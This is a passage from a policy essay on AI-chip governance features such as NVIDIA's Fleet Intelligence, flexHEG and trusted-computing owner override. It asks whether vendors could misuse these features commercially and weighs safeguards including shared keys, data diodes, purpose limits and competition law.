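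Competition is also growing. According to Huxiu, Google and Amazon now sell their chips to other companies, OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars to use other makers' chips. AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* (2026) reported in November that chips from smaller rivals were starting to win over customers.

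But this has not yet weakened NVIDIA much. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes NVIDIA's dominance spreading from training AI models to running them, where rivals had hoped to do better. Huxiu notes that even the companies with their own chips still spend most of their capital budgets on NVIDIA's products.

A vendor could also exempt the five giants by contract and charge everybody else. A neocloud whose customers have written their software for CUDA can't easily replace its GPUs with Google's chips, and its orders are too small to give it much leverage over NVIDIA. NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. It may have chosen them because of smuggling or because of their weak bargaining power, but either way the requirement shows that NVIDIA can impose terms on them.

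The law wouldn't do much to stop a vendor from charging these customers. Copyright law may protect the lock, state repair laws mainly cover replacement parts, and the Chip Security Act would not forbid a vendor from using location data for its own business. Competition law offers some protection, but only after a long case.

The prediction is therefore most plausible when applied to NVIDIA using tracking data against neoclouds. The tool exists, NVIDIA runs the servers, and using the data would cost it little. Paid operating licences are a more distant risk, because the hardware still needs development and customers would notice the charge. A vendor would struggle to impose either control on Google or Microsoft.

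### NVIDIA's promise and its mining limiter

In 2025, NVIDIA publicly opposed proposals for built-in controls that could remotely disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* declared that NVIDIA GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA argued that such a control would create a single point of failure for attackers to exploit, and compared a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

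Four years earlier, NVIDIA had sold graphics cards with the mining limiter. The table compares it with the controls that the statement rejects.

| | Control that NVIDIA rejects | Mining limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | someone at a distance | the card's own software, when it detects mining |
| Effect | disables the GPU | roughly halves the speed of one use |
| Does the buyer know? | not necessarily | yes, NVIDIA announced it |
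| Where it is | wired into the chip | driver and firmware, tied to the silicon |
| Can the owner turn it off? | no | no |

The limiter doesn't make NVIDIA's 2025 statement false, because it was not a kill switch or a secret backdoor. NVIDIA had also stopped including it in new drivers by then. But the limiter conflicts with what the statement says about the owner's control. NVIDIA defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" and condemned a hardwired switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The limiter was software, but it was neither optional nor under the user's control. Buyers knew about it but could refuse it only by not buying the card.

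NVIDIA objects to the parking brake because it lets the dealer decide when the customer may drive. NVIDIA used the limiter to make a similar decision about mining, though in advance and for every buyer. Its record is therefore consistent with its promise about remote shutdown, but not with a general principle that owners should control what their hardware does.

The statement also supports monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence met that description when it was optional, but consent means less now that a neocloud may have to accept the tool to get GPUs. Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this point about PCs in *Trusted Computing* (2003), arguing that the freedom to refuse attestation offers little protection if refusing cuts a person off from services they need.

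A voluntary promise is a weak safeguard for the same reason. Intel published a policy on owners' choice and control for its version of trusted computing. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, called the policy useful but said it could not prevent abuse, even if owners had to opt in. The industry group behind trusted computing also published principles that acknowledged risks to competition. EFF (2004) replied that such principles should shape the technology from the beginning.

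### What each safeguard would break

The table sets out the main proposals.

| Safeguard | Condition it breaks | Main cost | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent signers | the vendor controls the keys | slower updates and possible deadlock | the vendor and every signer |
| Published rules and open firmware | none directly, but commercial use becomes visible | outside review and lost trade secrets | the vendor |
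| Data flows in but not out | the feature can monitor the owner | regulators lose automatic reports | the vendor and regulators |
| Permanent limits on future rules | the feature can enforce commercial terms | less freedom to adapt public rules | the signers |
| Owner override | the feature can be used against the owner | public enforcement fails too | the vendor and regulators |
| Purpose limits in law | no law forbids commercial use | audits and disputes over motives | lawmakers |
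| Competition law | no law forbids commercial use | years of litigation | a regulator or court |

### Sharing the keys

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that flexHEG devices should accept a new rule only if all or most of the participating states have signed it. Suppose each of seven signers has an independent 10% chance of approving a rule that serves the vendor's commercial interests. If one signature is enough, a vendor that asks all seven has about a 52% chance of getting it. If five are required, the chance falls to about 0.02%. The true chance of getting five would be higher because real signers are not fully independent, and a vendor could persuade several allied governments with the same argument.

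Operating licences need the opposite arrangement. If a customer had to collect five of seven signatures to keep its chips running, any three signers could cut it off by refusing. If each signer again had a 10% chance of siding with the vendor, the risk of a cutoff would be 2.6%. Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of a group of major states could be enough, so a customer's chips would stop only if all of those states refused. However, a smuggler would also need only one lenient state to grant a licence.

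Shared keys would limit the vendor's ability to act quickly, and a signer could block an urgent change for political reasons. NVIDIA would also have to agree to give up sole control, which it has little commercial reason to do unless governments offer something in return, such as permission to export more chips.

Sharing the keys to the governance feature would not restrict the vendor's other locks. NVIDIA would presumably still sign its ordinary firmware and write its drivers, and it could use them to enforce a price tier without approval from any of the seven signers.

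### Rules that owners can read

*flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) also relies on openness. It sets out requirements for hardware that both an owner and a government could trust. The government may stop certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed, and the hardware should have no secret way to shut down a customer's work. No firmware update should let anyone covertly read the owner's data or tamper with it.

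Disclosure alone wouldn't rule out commercial use. A vendor could publish its Basic, Plus and Full tiers and meet the requirement, just as NVIDIA announced its mining limit. But disclosure would make secret favours harder. Gomes proposes recording every licence and every enforcement action in tamper-evident logs that independent auditors can examine. If a vendor kept refusing licences to customers who also bought AMD's chips, auditors would be able to see the pattern in the log.

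Owners also need to know that the chip follows the published rules. Aarne and Petrie point to open-source security projects such as OpenTitan as a possible basis for this, though such projects have limited funds and an expert could still hide a subtle weakness in an open design. Two countries that distrust each other could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, an increase of about $1,500 on a $30,000 chip.

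Dalrymple also says the hardware should work behind a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out. This would directly limit commercial use of data. Satellites could broadcast signed signals that a chip uses to check its own location, so the owner wouldn't have to report to anybody, and a vendor would learn nothing about utilisation or resale from the location check. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, sends readings to NVIDIA's servers. With a data diode, regulators would lose information too, and would have to trust the chip to enforce the rule by itself.

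Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to place permanent restrictions on future rules. In the earlier example of cluster tiers, a permanent rule could require the same size limit for every chip of the same model. That would prevent Basic and Plus tiers, but also stop governments from giving a trusted hospital a higher limit than an unknown company. Aarne and Petrie doubt that hardware could reliably recognise and reject every kind of abusive rule, though equal limits should be among the easier requirements to check.

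Aarne and Petrie also mention a location rule that leaves less room to discriminate between customers. Under this rule, a chip works wherever it can reach an authorised server quickly enough, so the server's operator can decide where chips work but can't single out one customer's chips from others in the same place. That would make the rule nearly useless to a vendor for collecting fees from individual customers.

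### Letting the owner override attestation

Schoen's solution for PCs, called Owner Override, would let an owner who was physically at the machine make it produce an attestation describing whatever software the owner chose, even if the machine was running something else. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. But a website could no longer use attestation to shut out people using a rival's browser. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* welcomed the idea as a way to keep most of the security benefits while largely removing the loss of control.

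Owner Override would defeat much of chip governance because the chip's owner is often the person the rule is meant to restrain. A developer who had trained a model above a legal limit could attest to a smaller training run, and an owner who had kept old firmware could report the new version. Checks on workloads and configurations would therefore be worthless against a dishonest owner. A location check based on timing might still work, because the override changes what a chip reports about its software but can't change the chip's identity or make its signals travel faster than light.

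Schoen acknowledged this kind of drawback. With Owner Override, people could not send data to an untrusted person's computer and still control what happened to it there. Companies that rent GPUs from a cloud provider have the same problem, because the provider owns the machines and could use the override to mislead them. Owner Override would therefore leave many AI customers worse off, even though it would protect people who own their PCs.

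Stefan Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, added that the override might not stop lock-in, because a service could skip attestation and instead require a secret that only its approved program can unlock. Bechtold also warned that anti-circumvention law might make some uses of the override illegal.

The companies that would have had to build an owner override had resisted the idea in regular contact with EFF, according to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*. For AI chips, regulators would have the same reason as vendors to refuse an override. A more realistic version would give owners control only over information that the public rule doesn't need. Owners could then hide the brand of their network equipment from the vendor, but not the size of a training run from the regulator.

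### Limits on purpose

Bechtold's alternative was to keep attestation truthful and regulate how companies use it. A service could reject a computer for security reasons, but not because it ran a competitor's equally secure software. The decrees that ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft were a partial precedent. They let Microsoft withhold some details of its security technology, but not merely to prevent competition.

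A similar rule for AI chips could allow an issuer to refuse an operating licence only for reasons listed in the public regulations, and could ban anyone from using location or utilisation data to set prices, restrict resale or punish customers for buying from a rival. Aarne and Petrie make the related proposal that governments could use national laws or even constitutions to restrict flexHEGs to serving international security.

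Companies can evade such a rule by disguising their motives. Bechtold warned that a company could easily describe an anti-competitive refusal as a security measure, and noted that the court in the Microsoft case had seen the same danger. Anderson suggested that the settlement gave Microsoft a reason to label everything it did as security. Regulators would need the vendor's licence records and pricing data to test its explanations, and customers would need a quick way to appeal, since an idle cluster loses money every day.

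Anderson also suggested removing legal protection from locks that a company uses against competitors. Under an old rule in British patent law, a patent holder who unlawfully tied customers to other products could not enforce the patent. By analogy, a vendor that used an operating licence to collect fees or block accessories would lose the right to sue people who circumvented it. This could also help smugglers, so lawmakers would have to keep export control penalties in place.

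In the United States, only Congress clearly has the power to create either rule. In 2003, Bechtold thought a US limit on the use of attestation was unrealistic in the near future. The best opportunity is probably a bill that requires a chip governance feature, because vendors and customers will already be bargaining over the bill's terms. Gomes would also make such mandates expire unless lawmakers renewed them, which would give customers a later chance to complain.

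### Competition law as a backstop

Competition law already applies and needs no new agreement, but a regulator or customer would first have to show that the vendor has enough market power. In the United States, the difference between the two estimates of NVIDIA's share could matter. In a 1945 case about the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly but doubted that 60% or 64% would be. American courts now look at more than market share, but NVIDIA would still have a strong reason to argue that the market includes the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves. EU courts normally presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, so either estimate would probably be enough there.

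The law also prohibits only some commercial uses. Even a dominant company can often legally charge customers different prices, but refusing licences to customers who buy from a rival would be much easier to challenge.

The EU's case against Microsoft shows that such a challenge can work, but the remedy took nine years, and an AI chip may be obsolete in five. Schoen had worried that attestation would let Microsoft shut out Samba, free software that lets other computers act as Windows file servers. Microsoft was already withholding technical information that rival servers needed. Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission in 1998, and the Commission ruled against Microsoft in 2004. Samba's developers got this information in December 2007, after Microsoft had lost in court.
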